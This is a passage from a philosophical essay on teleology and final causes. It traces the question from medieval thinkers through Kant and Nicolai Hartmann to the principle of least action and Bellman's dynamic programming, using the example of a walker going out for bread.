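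A purpose can also depend entirely on ordinary causes. In *Final Causes*, his 1971 symposium with Alan Montefiore, Sprigge describes a sense in which one thing occurs for the sake of another only if an intelligent being's activity is an efficient cause of the first thing, and that being knows of or believes in some system of efficient causes. The walker fits this description, believing that walking leads to the shop and that paying there leads to having bread. Sprigge adds that a maker could have created the whole world for a purpose, in this sense, only if maker and world both belonged to a universe governed by laws of efficient causation. This kind of purpose corresponds to Windelband's design and requires no backward causation.

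Some later events may explain earlier ones without causing them. In *Backwards explanation*, Jenkins and Nolan (2008) give examples such as "I am tidying my flat because my brother is coming to visit tomorrow" and "The volcano is smoking because it is going to erupt soon". They argue that attempts to replace these with some other "real" explanation fail. If they are right, explaining that the walker left "because of the bread" need not identify a cause. But explanation by a later event is not enough for teleology, since a volcano does not smoke for the sake of erupting.

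### Laws that direct things towards an end

In *What Would Teleological Causation Be?* (2006), John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan tried to describe a kind of teleology that does not require later events to cause earlier ones. In their model, as Kodaj sets it out, an imaginary rock seeks the centre of the Earth, somewhat as rocks do in Aristotle's physics, and a law of motion includes the rock's end.

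Hawthorne and Nolan's law compares only the next stretch of each path the rock could take. At any moment, the rock moves in whichever way will, for some period afterwards, take it towards the centre faster than any alternative that the obstacles allow. This law correctly predicts that a rock falling into a well with a bucket in the way will land in the bucket. If the law instead said that the rock always takes the path that will get it to the centre soonest, it would wrongly predict that the rock goes round the bucket, because the rock would get further that way.

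The law applies to the rock's fall whether or not the rock ever reaches the centre of the Earth. It therefore avoids the objections that an end may never exist and that it comes too late to be a cause. But it does so because the centre lies in a definite direction at every moment of the fall. The rock's future arrival plays no part, so this is not the teleology of the end as Windelband understood it.

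To cover goals in general, such laws would have to specify an outcome, a way to measure progress towards it, and the alternatives open at each moment. They would also have to be basic, because if we could derive the law from a force acting on the rock at each moment, the force would explain the fall and the law would be a convenient summary.

Kodaj's main objection is that we cannot generally measure progress by speed. A king may delay his campaign to win a more decisive victory, and a foetus does not become a healthy baby by developing as fast as possible. He also imagines a "Moon Stone" that jumps most of the remaining distance to the Moon every five seconds and falls towards the Earth in between. It obeys Hawthorne and Nolan's law during each fall, so their account implies that it is then seeking the centre of the Earth, although it reaches the Moon within about fifteen seconds. The example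 is far-fetched, but it is a fair test of a general definition. The law is false of real stones, since a stone released on the International Space Station does not obey it.

### The principle of least action

Some successful laws of physics involve comparing whole paths and specifying where they end. In the eighteenth century, Pierre Maupertuis proposed that every physical process uses the smallest possible amount of a quantity called action, and he took this economy as a sign of a final cause at work in nature. In the version now usually taught, the action is an object's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment, added up over the whole journey.

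Suppose that a ball goes straight up from the ground and lands 2 seconds later, and ignore air resistance. Consider the possible flights in which its height after *t* seconds is

y = a t(2 − t).

All of them start and finish on the ground, and *a* is the greatest height in metres. The ball's velocity is 2a(1 − t), so its kinetic energy per kilogram is 2a²(1 − t)². Gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, so its potential energy per kilogram is 9.8a t(2 − t). Over the 2 seconds, the kinetic energy adds up to (4/3)a² and the potential energy to (4/3)(9.8a). The action per kilogram is therefore

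S = (4/3)(a² − 9.8a) = (4/3)[(a − 4.9)² − 24.01].

A square is never negative, so S is smallest when a = 4.9. The action is then about −32.0, compared with −27.2 for a flight that reaches 3 metres and −26.1 for one that reaches 7. No flight of another shape has a smaller action, because any departure from the best path that begins and ends at zero adds half the square of its own velocity, summed over the flight, which cannot be negative.

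The ordinary calculation starts from the launch. The ball leaves the ground at 9.8 metres per second, and gravity reduces its upward velocity by 9.8 metres per second every second. Its height after t seconds is 9.8t − 4.9t² metres, or 4.9t(2 − t). It stops rising after 1 second, at 4.9 metres, and lands after 2 seconds.

We assumed that the ball landed after 2 seconds and worked out how fast it must have left the ground. The ordinary calculation assumes the launch speed and derives the time of landing. We can therefore infer either from the other, but this doesn't show that the landing brings about the launch. Our calculation also doesn't explain why the ball landed after 2 seconds, since we assumed that it did.

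Poręba sees a stronger hint of the future's influence in a similar law about light. When light passes from air into water, it takes roughly the quickest route between two points, so its path through the air seems to depend on how fast it will later travel in the water. He thinks forward causation cannot explain this. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, he says, light has already travelled along its future path when it crosses the surface, and this can influence what happens there. He admits that this is hypothetical.

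The wave theory of light has a simpler explanation. The part of a wave that enters the water first slows down first, so the wave turns. Poręba does not accept this as a causal explanation, because light ultimately consists of photons. But the standard quantum calculation includes slow routes as well as quick ones. Contributions from routes near the quickest reinforce one another, and the rest largely cancel out. This explains why light takes the quickest route without supposing that it aims to. As Poręba notes, the actual route sometimes takes the most time instead of the least, which is hard to reconcile with Maupertuis's idea of economy.

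Philosophers of physics disagree about whether the laws leave room for influence from the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Evans argued in a 2015 paper that the known structure of reality does not exclude backward causation. He assumes that the future is as real as the past and that the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time. Tim Maudlin argued in 2002 that allowing causes to run both ways means abandoning the picture of the past generating the future, along with the mathematical convenience of local theories. Another possibility is that the law is a condition on the ball's whole flight, and that neither the launch nor the landing generates the rest. We cannot settle the dispute by observing the ball, because its flight is the same on every view.

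Even if Evans is right, the principle of least action does not give the ball a goal. Suppose somebody leans out of a window and catches it after 1.5 seconds, at a height of about 3.7 metres. If we take the catch as the final point and repeat the calculation, we get the same path up to that moment. Any point on the path after the start would serve equally well as the "end", so the ball cannot fail to reach it. The walker's goal was still to buy bread when the walk ended at a locked door, so the walker did fail to reach it.

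## The idea of the end as the cause

The walker who set out to buy bread bought none, but had bread in mind from the start, so it is natural to look for the cause of the walk in the walker's mind. "The bread in the walker's mind" could mean either the walker's thinking and wanting or what the walker thought of and wanted. The thinking and wanting are present states of a person and can cause a walk as other present things can, whereas what the walker wanted was a purchase that never happened. Philosophers writing in Arabic and Latin argued for about six centuries over which of these is the cause, and several hoped to say that both are.

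### The end in the soul

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (about 980–1037) wrote what became the standard account of final causes at Paris and Oxford. He asked why anyone should call an end a prior cause when it is the effect of all the other causes. He answered that an end can exist in two ways. When you go to meet a friend, the meeting already exists in your soul, where it is a cause of your going. It does not yet exist in reality, where it will be an effect of your going. Avicenna could therefore say that the end causes its own coming into existence.

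Avicenna's view sounds like the teleology of the design, but Pasnau argues in his essay in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* that Avicenna meant something stronger. Avicenna believed that the forms of things exist in the soul. When you go to a meeting, the meeting that will take place therefore also exists in your mind, and the meeting itself, as you conceive it, moves you to go. An earlier historian, Anneliese Maier, took Avicenna to mean that only the idea of the goal moves you. Pasnau admits that he and Maier both relied on a single text in translation.

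Thomas Aquinas gave a similar answer. He wrote that an end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention, and that in this way it counts as a cause. Pasnau points out that Aquinas never grants that only the thought is a cause, though modern readers will probably take him that way. In another work, Aquinas says that the end itself is a cause, although it contributes only through the agent's thoughts.

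If an end can cause something only by being in a mind, then whatever acts for an end needs a mind, either its own or somebody else's. Aquinas also held that every agent acts for an end, because otherwise it would no more do one thing than another. Pasnau explains that Aquinas combined these claims by holding that people set their own ends and God directs everything that lacks reason, as an archer directs an arrow. On this view, an oak seedling grows for the sake of the mature tree because God has the tree in mind.

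Duns Scotus still had to answer the dilemma that an end which exists is already achieved, while one that does not exist causes nothing. He replied that an end can exist as an object of thought before it is achieved, just as a rose exists in your intellect when you think about it. Scotus used this kind of existence to explain knowledge in general. The sun acts on a rock, but the rock does not thereby have the sun in mind, so knowing a thing must involve more than being acted on by it. A purchase that exists only as an object of thought can be an end because nobody has made it yet, and it can be a cause because, he insisted, existence in thought is real existence.

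His reply works only if the purchase in thought and the purchase in the shop are the same thing. If they are two things, the purchase in thought is the cause and the purchase in the shop is the end, so the end still causes nothing. A defender could say that a single purchase may exist in thought and never take place in the shop. But nobody bought anything on the morning when the shop was shut, so it is hard to see what the purchase in the walker's mind was identical with.

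### The bath and the wish to be healthy

Averroes (1126–1198), the Andalusian commentator on Aristotle, gave the idea of the end and the end itself different causal roles. In his example, translated by Pasnau, the form of a hammam, or public bath, in our soul makes us want to bathe and sets us moving, and the form outside the soul is what we move towards. Averroes concluded that the bath in the soul is the efficient cause of the motion, while the real one is "an end for the motion and not an agent". This is close to the distinction Windelband drew some seven centuries later between the design and the end, but Averroes did not claim that the end produces the motion.

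William of Ockham took his side. He argued that people walk for the sake of their health, and that they do not love health merely as something in the mind. A sick person who thinks of health already has it in the mind, but still wants to be well. So if the final cause is whatever we love and act for, it must be real health outside the mind.

In his early work, Ockham held a view much like Scotus's, that the castle a builder plans exists in the mind as a conceived object. He later gave up these objects and held that an act of thinking can represent a thing without them. His argument about health does not depend on this change, because even if there were a castle in the builder's mind, the builder would want the one made of stone.

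Ockham then had to explain how health could be a cause before it existed. He held that something that does not exist fails to be a cause only if nobody loves or desires it. We can love health that we do not have and may never have, so it can be a final cause. He compared this with thinking. Thinking of Homer does not imply that Homer exists, and loving health as a real condition of the body does not imply that anybody has it.

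The fullest version of this argument survives in notes by a student whom Pasnau describes as unsympathetic and only marginally competent, but Ockham also makes the claim about non-existent ends in his *Quodlibetal Questions*. His view of human action is more consistent than his view of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Causation* says he hardly had a uniform position on whether final causes explain anything in nature that efficient causes do not.

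Pasnau finds Ockham's position more plausible than the appeal to a second existence in the mind, on the grounds that we fear and desire the future, and it is no more mysterious that the future motivates us. Someone who fears a flood is afraid of water in the house, not of an idea. This is right about what we fear, but a flood does not have to do anything for people to fear it, and they may stack sandbags against a flood that never comes. Ockham showed that we can want something that does not exist. It does not follow that the thing we want is a cause, unless calling it a cause means only that we want it and act accordingly.

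Ockham came close to accepting this. He agreed with Aristotle that ends move things only metaphorically, and took "the end moves an agent" to mean that the agent loves the end and does something for its sake. Nothing really passes from the end to the agent. In his later essay, Pasnau calls the dispute between the followers of Avicenna and Averroes mainly verbal, since both sides agree that the bather seeks the real bath and acts through a conception of it. That seems fair, but neither side needs Windelband's stronger claim that the future reality determines its means.

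### The doctor who wants to heal Socrates

John Buridan (about 1300–1361) wrote that if you ask an old woman why she is going to church or to the market, she will say that she is going for the sake of hearing mass or buying a tunic. Everyone answers like this, as if by natural impulse, and Buridan thought that we should not entirely dismiss what everyone accepts. But he thought we could reinterpret it. Strictly speaking, the woman should say that she wants or intends to hear mass.

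He argues that a doctor's treatment of Socrates depends on the doctor's desire to heal him. The doctor's intention does not depend on Socrates' later health, because that health does not exist and perhaps never can, if Socrates is incurable. The example of the shut shop supports the same conclusion, since the walker would have set out whether or not a purchase followed.

Buridan's argument requires only that an effect depend in some way on its cause, not that every cause work like a push. Pasnau sympathizes with Ockham but thinks Buridan has the better argument. Ockham himself described a true cause as something that brings about the effect when present and without which the effect does not occur, but he did not make clear how a future recovery could meet that standard.

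"End" can mean the result we bring about, such as a house, or the person for whose sake we do it, such as the future occupant. Buridan accepted that the person can be a final cause, since the person already exists. Åkerlund points out that a doctor may wrongly believe there is a patient, a problem Buridan apparently did not address. Suppose a doctor hurries across town to treat a man who, unknown to the doctor, died an hour ago. The patient cannot be the final cause of this journey, so the doctor's conception of him may have to take his place. If the conception explains this journey, it presumably also explains the same journey to a living patient. Åkerlund notes that the problem does not arise for God, whom Buridan regarded as the end of all things, since God must exist if he directs everything towards himself.

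Historians disagree about how much of final causation Buridan meant to keep. Åkerlund thinks he accepted a narrow kind tied to rational agents. Lagerlund (2023), in *Buridan's Radical View of Final Causality and Its Influence*, argues that he rejected final causality and kept only the vocabulary of ends. Part of Lagerlund's evidence is that three later writers, the last of whom died in 1531, discussed Buridan in detail and understood him this way. This is good evidence of Buridan's influence, but it is not conclusive about what he intended.

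### Health as an abstract ideal

Buridan always took the doctor's end to be a particular result, the health of Socrates. Pasnau suggests that a defender of final causes should instead say that the end is health, an abstract ideal. The doctor's desire depends on a grasp of what health is, not on whether Socrates recovers. Because the ideal is not a future event, it cannot come too late or fail to occur.

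The proposal also suits the many cases in which people have no particular result in mind. A doctor may look for a cure in order to save lives without thinking of Socrates, and someone who plants a rose garden is not aiming at exactly the roses that will come up. Buridan noticed such cases and thought it absurd that an intention concerning human beings should depend on everybody in Rome. The intention need not depend on them if its object is abstract. The walker's goal, which is some bread or other, also fits this proposal better than the view that one particular future purchase is the cause.

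The drawback is that we must believe in abstract ideals and explain what kind of existence they have. Ockham could not have believed in them because, as a nominalist, he held that everything that exists is particular. Pasnau himself doubts that the gain outweighs this drawback.

It is also unclear whether the ideal would be a cause. If health is an unchanging ideal, it existed last year, before the doctor had heard of Socrates, so it cannot explain why the treatment begins today. The treatment begins today because the doctor learned of the illness and wanted to cure it. The ideal may help us describe what the desire is for, but the desire prompts the treatment. Ockham's point about health in the mind applies here too, because the doctor wants Socrates to be well rather than wanting health in the abstract.

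### Knowledge as a condition

The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) made one of the last major attempts to keep the end itself as a cause. In *De fine hominis disp. 1, sect. 3* (translated in 2011), he took it as certain that an end moves the will because it is good, and that it can do so only if the agent knows of it. He asked whether being known is part of what moves the will or only a condition that must hold first. Suárez thought it was a condition, and compared it with nearness. Fire has to be near wood to burn it, but the heat does the burning. Similarly, the walker must think of bread before it can have any attraction, but the attraction lies in the bread.

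Suárez supported this by contrasting two desires. Someone contemplating a rose may want only to go on contemplating it, and then the rose's being known is part of what that person wants. Someone who wants health wants to have it. The thought of health does not satisfy the will, which is frustrated if health does not follow. Suárez inferred that health moves the will according to health's real being. But he denied that health must already exist to do this, because he held that an end moves the will only metaphorically, through the agent's knowledge of it.

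The contrast shows what would satisfy a desire, which need not be what produced it. A drink would satisfy my thirst, but the lack of one made me thirsty. Suárez's own qualifications support this view. He says that we are moved by the goodness an object has or that we think it has, and he discusses someone who gives alms while believing it wrong. The act of will is then bad, although almsgiving is good. If a false belief about a thing's value can direct the will just as a true one does, the cause is more likely to be the belief than the value.

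Suárez could answer that even a false belief presents something as really good, not merely as good in the mind. That is true, but it again tells us what the belief is about. Schmid's *Francisco Suárez on Causation* (2022) shows why this was a serious difficulty for Suárez. He defined a cause as a principle that gives being to something else, and when he first applied the definition, he set the final cause aside, remarking that its contribution was very obscure. According to Penner's *Motio Metaphorica* (2025), Aristotelians agreed that the end's causality was a metaphorical motion, but they did not agree on what the metaphor meant.

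### Hobbes and Spinoza

Thomas Hobbes argued in *De Corpore* (1655) that only a moving body in contact with another can cause it to move. He allowed final causes only in things that have sense and will, and held that even there a final cause is an efficient cause. In *Leviathan* (1651) he had written that voluntary movements such as walking always depend on an earlier thought of where to go and which way, and he called imagination their first internal beginning. He took such thoughts to be small motions inside the body, so on his account the thought of a destination literally moves the walker's legs.

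Spinoza reached a similar view of human purposes. In the preface to the fourth part of his *Ethics* (1677), he wrote that calling being lived in the final cause of a house means only that somebody imagined the comforts of domestic life and had an appetite to build a house. The so-called final cause is this appetite, which is really an efficient cause. People treat it as a first cause because they usually do not know what caused their appetites.

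That last remark takes the reduction a step further than Buridan did. The walker's wish for bread also has causes, such as hunger or an empty cupboard, so the design is one stage in a series of causes and need not be the first. The design still affects what the walker does, since the cupboard would have been just as empty if the walker had decided to eat potatoes.

Hobbes and Spinoza left open the harder question of whether it matters that a desire is a desire *for* something. A shopping list can block a drain whatever its words mean. If the wish for bread moved the walker's legs regardless of what it was a wish for, the explanation would have nothing to do with bread. Jonathan Bennett reads Spinoza as holding that not even our present thoughts about the future explain what we do, but Pasnau replies that Spinoza himself speaks of people acting on account of an end.

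There is some reason to think that what a desire is for affects behaviour. People who want bread go to the baker's and people who want stamps go to the post office, so what they do varies with what they want. But an accompanying physical difference may be the sole cause, and philosophers of action still argue about how reasons can be causes.

### Kant's definition of a purpose

Immanuel Kant gave the most exact formulation of the teleology of the design. In section 10 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he defined a purpose as the object of a concept, insofar as the concept causes that object. A table is a purpose in this sense because the carpenter's concept of a table helped bring it into existence. Kant called this relation purposiveness, which Teufel, in *Kant and Teleology*, translates as "the causality of a concept with respect to its object". In the same section, Kant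 described the will as the capacity to act on such concepts, so his account includes both parts of Windelband's design, the idea and the act of will.

In this definition, the cause is the concept of the table, and the purpose is the table itself, which comes later. Kant later gave the example of a house that someone builds to rent out. The idea of the rent leads the person to build the house, and the house then brings in the rent. This isn't circular, because the idea of the rent and the rent itself are different things.

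Teufel emphasises that the definition concerns a thing's origin rather than its use. It covers anything whose concept helped to produce it, so a hammer qualifies whether or not it is good for driving nails. Teufel acknowledges that in practice we can hardly explain what a hammer is without mentioning nails, but Kant wanted to isolate the part of the idea that does not depend on what particular people want.

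### Treating organisms as if someone had designed them

No one has observed a concept causing an oak to grow. Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, reconstructs Kant's account of living things, starting with cases in which being useful doesn't prove that something has a purpose. Suppose that a sea recedes and leaves sandy soil in which pine trees flourish. We can explain why the sea receded without mentioning the trees, so we have no reason to say that it receded for their sake. Saying that one thing exists for another implies that the benefit explains why the first thing exists.

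In Kant's sense, the parts of a natural end must be there because of their functions in the whole, and they must also produce and organise one another with no outside maker. A watch meets only the first condition. Its spring could have had other shapes, and a watchmaker gave it this one because of what it does in the whole watch.

It is hard to see how anything could meet both conditions. On Kreines's reading, Kant argued that if the parts of a thing are really there because of the whole, the thing must originate in a concept. We cannot learn from experience that natural things originate this way. Kant therefore held that we inevitably see living things as natural ends, but can neither know that they are nor explain them as such. He thought no future Newton would explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone, yet he insisted that mechanism might, for all we know, have produced it.

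On this view, a biologist may investigate an eye as if somebody had designed it for seeing, since this is a good way to find out how its parts work. According to Kreines, Kant intended this approach as a guide in the search for mechanical explanations, not as a rival to them. Teufel thinks the approach is less optional than "as if" suggests, because although we cannot perceive what an organ is for, we would not pick it out as an organ without taking it to be for something.

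On either reading, Kant offers a way of studying organisms but does not explain why they have the parts they have. If a heart only looks as if someone designed it, then no design caused it, and its actual cause remains to be found.

### Whether Kant confused the end with the design

Windelband thought that organisms were a genuine case of the teleology of the end, and that Kant had found this case without recognising it. Kant tried to understand organisms causally, but because he accepted only mechanical explanation in science, he could make sense of them only by comparing nature to a human craftsman. Nature has no designs, so he could say only that it acts as if it had them. Windelband blamed this on Kant's decision to base his system on Newton's mechanics, which did not allow the future to determine the past.

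Teufel has found at least three passages in which Kant, contrary to his own definition, calls the concept that causes a thing its "purpose". These passages support Windelband's remark that the two ideas are easily confused, but they are lapses of wording, and the main step in Kant's argument does not depend on them. If the parts of a thing are there because of a whole that they have yet to form, something must give the whole an influence before it exists, and a concept of the whole could do that. Kant was in effect responding to the objection from the future, and Windelband, who wanted to reject Kant's conclusion, had no adequate answer to that objection.

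Although Kant argued that a truly organised being would require a concept, he did not conclude that nature contained such a concept. If he had merely mistaken ends for designs, he would have had no reason to avoid that conclusion.

### Whether it is a defect to be an ordinary cause

Windelband also objected that a design is just another cause that precedes its effect, so the teleology of design is not really teleology. He was right that a design is a cause. Hobbes and Spinoza had said the same and considered it progress.

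Explaining something by its goal does not have to exclude explaining it by an earlier cause. The neighbour who asks about the walk wants to know what it was for, and learns this on being told that the walker wanted bread. That desire is the earlier cause, and the explanation mentions the goal because we need it to say which desire it was.

Designs also differ from other efficient causes in ways that justify a separate name. A design can concern something that never comes about, while a magnet cannot attract iron that does not exist. A design can be mistaken, as it was on the morning the shop was shut. It also includes beliefs about what leads to what, so a walker who finds the street closed may take another one, whereas a rolling ball that meets a wall does not look for a way round. Designs come before their effects, but so does heat, and nobody calls heat a false or perverse form of pushing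 for that reason.

His complaint does show that once the desire for bread explains the walk, the future purchase adds nothing to the explanation. We also give up Aristotle's hope of explaining craftsmen and plants in the same way, unless some mind is responsible for the plants.

### Unconscious purpose

One way to extend the teleology of the design to plants is to suppose that something in an oak seedling unconsciously aims at the mature tree. Windelband connected this idea with the vitalists of his time, who believed that living things contain a power that physics and chemistry do not describe. They called this power a vital force, an entelechy or a dominant. Windelband mentioned Leibniz, Fichte and Eduard von Hartmann as earlier sources.

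Windelband saw two reasons in psychology for believing in the unconscious. The first was that memories must exist in some form even when we are not recalling them, and he did not think that form could be something physical in the brain. The second was that we have wishes and moods whose motives we do not know. If we need the unconscious to understand people, he thought, we might cautiously extend it to the rest of living nature. But nobody could say what it was, except that it resembled the mind, so it remained "only a name for an unsolved problem".

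Few scientists today would share his view that a stored memory cannot be physical, which weakens one of the two reasons. His verdict is also too harsh if we apply it to people. The walker may spend the whole journey thinking about a quarrel and still be on the way to buy bread. We know whose intention it is and roughly when the walker formed it, and the walker could tell us about it if asked. An unconscious purpose of this sort is a design that its owner is not currently thinking about.

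We know nothing comparable about the seedling's supposed purpose. If its vital force includes something that stands for the mature tree, the seedling has a design, and a vitalist should be able to say what that something is and how it directs the growth of a leaf. If the force includes no such thing, to call it purposive is only to say that oak seedlings regularly grow into oaks, which is what we wanted to explain.

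## How a plan is worked out backwards and carried out forwards

How an aim directs particular steps needs explaining in people as well as in seedlings. Someone going out to buy bread turns left on leaving home, though the thought of bread doesn't include which way to turn. Something must connect the aim with that first step, and if the future purchase does nothing, the connection must lie in what the person thinks before setting out.

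The German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann (1882–1950) carefully explained this connection in *Teleologisches Denken* ("Teleological Thinking", 1951). He is not Eduard von Hartmann, whom Windelband mentioned in connection with the unconscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann*, he began in the Marburg school of neo-Kantianism and then led a revival of ontology, the study of what exists and in what ways.

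### Hartmann's three stages

Scanziani (2019), in *Das teleologische Denken bei Nicolai Hartmann*, explains that Hartmann rejected the view that an end is a cause acting from the future. He kept the idea of acting for an end, but divided such action into three stages.

A person begins by thinking of a future result and making it their end. The thought exists before the result does. The person then chooses the means by working back from the end. A walker who wants bread must pay at the counter, which requires getting to the shop, which requires leaving the house. The walker can leave the house at once, so the search for means stops there. The walker then carries out the plan forwards, leaving the house, walking to the shop and, if it is open, buying a loaf. Each step leads to the next by ordinary cause and effect.

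In the middle stage, the planner works backwards from the goal, but the thinking itself moves forwards in time. Hartmann distinguished real time, in which everything happens, including thinking, from time as we picture it, in which we can move through events in either direction. At five to nine the walker may think of the counter and, a few seconds later, of the front door, even though the walker will reach the door first.

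The last stage is an ordinary series of causes, so, as Hartmann pointed out, we cannot tell by looking at it whether anyone chose those causes as means. A log that rolls into a stream may dam it just as well as one that somebody put there. The second log is a means because somebody wanted a dam and chose the log to make one.

### Relying on what causes what

The middle stage depends on what the person can, in Windelband's words, "know or assume" about causes, and an assumption may be false. If the walker wrongly believes that a new shop round the corner sells bread, the walker will still go there, but will probably not find any.

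Windelband's example of "causality in the service of teleology" was a machine, which serves our purposes because its parts reliably act on one another as we expect. Hartmann made a similar point about nature. We cannot remake forces much stronger than we are, but because they work blindly and regularly, we can use them as means, as a miller does by putting a wheel under falling water.

### The last step found is the first one taken

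Aristotle described the middle stage of Hartmann's account long before Hartmann. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, people take an end for granted and consider how to attain it. If several means would do, they look for the easiest and best. If there is only one, they ask how to bring that about, and so on until they reach a first cause, which is the last thing they discover. Aristotle writes that what is "last in the order of analysis" seems to be "first in the order ...".

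Aristotle compares this with solving a problem in geometry. According to a note to one translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the geometer imagines the required figure already drawn and asks what conditions it implies, until they reach something they know how to draw. Suppose the task is to draw an equilateral triangle on a given line. The triangle's third corner would be as far from each end of the line as the ends are from each other, so it would lie on two circles, one centred on each end. We know how to draw circles, so we draw them first and then the triangle.

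Aristotle also describes a doctor who reasons that health requires a balanced state of the body, that this requires warmth, and that rubbing will produce warmth. The treatment then starts with the rubbing.

The search does not always succeed. If we need money and cannot get it, Aristotle says, we give up. Otherwise, we stop searching when we reach something that we can do ourselves or that our friends can do for us. We do not deliberate about whether the thing in front of us is bread or whether it is properly baked, because we can perceive that.

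Aristotle's account, unlike Hartmann's, has no stage at which people set their ends. Aristotle says a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. But people sometimes wonder whether to buy bread at all, often after working out how far they would have to walk. Aristotle could reply that bread is then a means to some further end, such as breakfast. That reply is plausible, but it implies that the ends nobody deliberates about are rather remote from most daily errands.

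Some purposeful activities have no later result to work back from. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács analysed labour much as Hartmann analysed action, beginning with the setting of a goal and the choice of means. Tertulian, in *Hartmann e Lukács*, thinks Hartmann influenced Lukács more than Lukács wanted to admit. According to Telos Press, Lukács's former student Agnes Heller objected that if we treat all activity as labour, we lose Aristotle's distinction between making and doing. Her objection seems to apply to Hartmann's stages too. Someone who goes for a stroll because they enjoy strolling has a purpose, but they are not trying to bring about a further result.

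### A choice between two roads

The easiest means is harder to find when an easy first step leads to a difficult second one. Suppose two roads lead from home to the shop, each with a corner on the way. On road A, the corner is 1 minute from home and the shop is 6 minutes beyond it. On road B, the corner is 4 minutes from home and the shop is 2 minutes beyond it.

We can calculate the best route by working backwards from the shop, where the remaining time is 0. The shop is 6 minutes from the corner on road A and 2 minutes from the corner on road B. From home, road A takes 1 + 6 = 7 minutes and road B takes 4 + 2 = 6. The walker should choose B, even though its first stretch is 3 minutes longer.

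The general rule is

V(s) = min[c(s,s') + V(s')].

Here s is where the walker is, s' is a place they can reach in one stretch, and c(s,s') is the cost of that stretch. V(s) is the lowest possible cost of getting from s to the shop, and "min" means we try every available s' and keep the smallest total. The rule gives V at each place in terms of V at the next, so we begin at the shop, where V is zero.

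The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed rules of this kind under the name "dynamic programming". His *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) derived them from the principle that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation it led to. Suppose the walker absent-mindedly takes road A. From the corner, the shop is 6 minutes ahead, or 7 minutes away if the walker goes back home, which takes 1 minute, and then takes road B. The walker should carry on, even though road A was the wrong choice. Bellman's *On a routing problem* (RAND, 1956) applies the method to a set of cities linked by roads, where travel times depend on traffic and road quality as well as distance.

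Working backwards is convenient but not essential. We could have added up each route from home and compared 7 with 6. Bellman thought comparing every complete sequence of decisions was reasonable but often impractical. If the walk had ten stages with two corners at each, and every corner led to both corners of the next stage, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. Working backwards would take only 19 comparisons, one at home and one at each corner of the first nine stages. Working forwards would also take 19 if we noted the quickest way to reach each corner from home.

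A plan can also be worked out forwards, which is a problem for Hartmann if he meant that thought must literally travel back from the end. He could answer that someone who works forwards still chooses a route because of where it leads, and that seems to be all he needs. Working backwards does have a practical advantage, because it gives a walker the best next step from every corner, including those reached by mistake.

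The example also shows how a person can choose between means to the same end. Wanting bread gives the walker no reason to prefer either road. They choose B because they also want a short walk.

### Changing the future without telling the walker

The walker's choice at the front door depends on how long they believe the last stretch of road B will take, so the stretch itself does not act backwards on the choice. We can test this by changing the road and the belief separately. Suppose roadworks have lengthened the last stretch from 2 minutes to 5, and the walker has not heard about them. The walker still takes road B and arrives after 9 minutes, when road A would have taken 7. Now suppose there are no roadworks, but a neighbour wrongly says there are. The walker takes road A and spends 7 minutes on a journey that could have taken 6.

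If the roads stay the same but the shop shuts without the walker knowing, the remaining times are still 6 and 2, the totals are still 7 and 6, and the walker still takes road B. If the walker had known it was shut, they would have found no route to bread there and would have given up or thought of another shop.

Every quantity in the calculation is an estimate in the walker's mind before the first step, even if the walker is unsure what will happen. When a decision could have several outcomes, Bellman averaged over them, giving more weight to the more likely ones. A walker who thinks that the shop is shut one morning in ten can allow for that, but the walker already has this estimate at nine o'clock, whether or not the shop turns out to be open.

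The end still makes a difference. A walker who wanted stamps would have put the zero at the post office and might have taken another road. But which end the walker has is a fact about the walker now, so the end can determine the means even though it doesn't exist yet.

### What the will adds

A neighbour who already has bread can work out that road B is the quicker route and still stay at home. Windelband's design includes acts of will as well as an idea. The example shows that the idea is not enough to produce action, but it does not show what else is necessary.

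An act of will may be only the desire for an end, applied to the first step towards it, rather than something added to that desire. Aristotle defines choice as deliberate desire of things in our power, and says that people stop inquiring and choose once they have traced the means back to something they can do themselves. On this view, a walker who wants bread works out that taking road B is the way to get it, and so comes to want to take road B.

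Yet someone can want bread, know the best way to get it, and still stay at the table. Perhaps they want to stay there more than they want bread, in which case Aristotle's account is enough. Or perhaps they have not decided, and deciding involves more than having a strongest desire. A person who decides on Saturday night to go out for bread at nine on Sunday seems to settle a question that the desire had left open, because they set an alarm and stop considering other breakfasts. The calculation is compatible with both views, since it only identifies the best step for someone who has that end.

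### Whether only conscious beings can plan

Hartmann argued that only a consciousness can select means backwards from an end, and that without such selection no process is directed towards an end. If he was right, an oak seedling has no ends. He agreed that the parts of a living thing are strikingly well fitted to one another, but held that they can fit this well without acting for any purpose. Like Kant, he accepted the idea of purpose in biology only as a guide to research. He dismissed "unconscious intelligence" as a contradiction because he thought only a consciousness could set an end.

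*Anticipation and future vision in Nicolai Hartmann's ontology* more cautiously suggests that human anticipation is "possibly" the only authentic kind. This restriction to humans has never been generally accepted. *Zweckbegriff und Organismus* observes that the use of purposes to understand nature has always had determined defenders as well as critics.

Hartmann's best argument is that an end nobody has achieved yet can exist only in the mind, and that choosing the means to it requires the ability to picture other times. This is a good reason to think that a planner needs a representation, a present state that stands for something absent, but not that the representation must be conscious.

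He also had a more general argument. Scanziani describes his view that reality has layers, including living things and, above them, mind. A higher layer can use what belongs to a lower one, as planning uses causes. But a principle that first appears in a higher layer cannot govern a lower one, so purposes, which first appear with mind, cannot govern the growth of plants. This argument assumes that purposes first appear with mind, which anyone who believes that plants have purposes will reject.

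A car's navigation system can carry out Bellman's calculation. Given a destination, it compares the possible routes and displays the first turn, and few people suppose that it is conscious. Hartmann could reply that a consciousness still came before the selection, because the driver chose the destination and engineers wrote the program. His claim would then remain literally true, but it would be considerably weaker, because the selection itself could take place in something that is not conscious. The remaining question is whether only a conscious being could have set it up. Trained AI models make this question more pressing, because researchers have found signs that some of them plan, though no engineer programmed them to.

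## Whether explaining an action by its purpose means citing a mental cause

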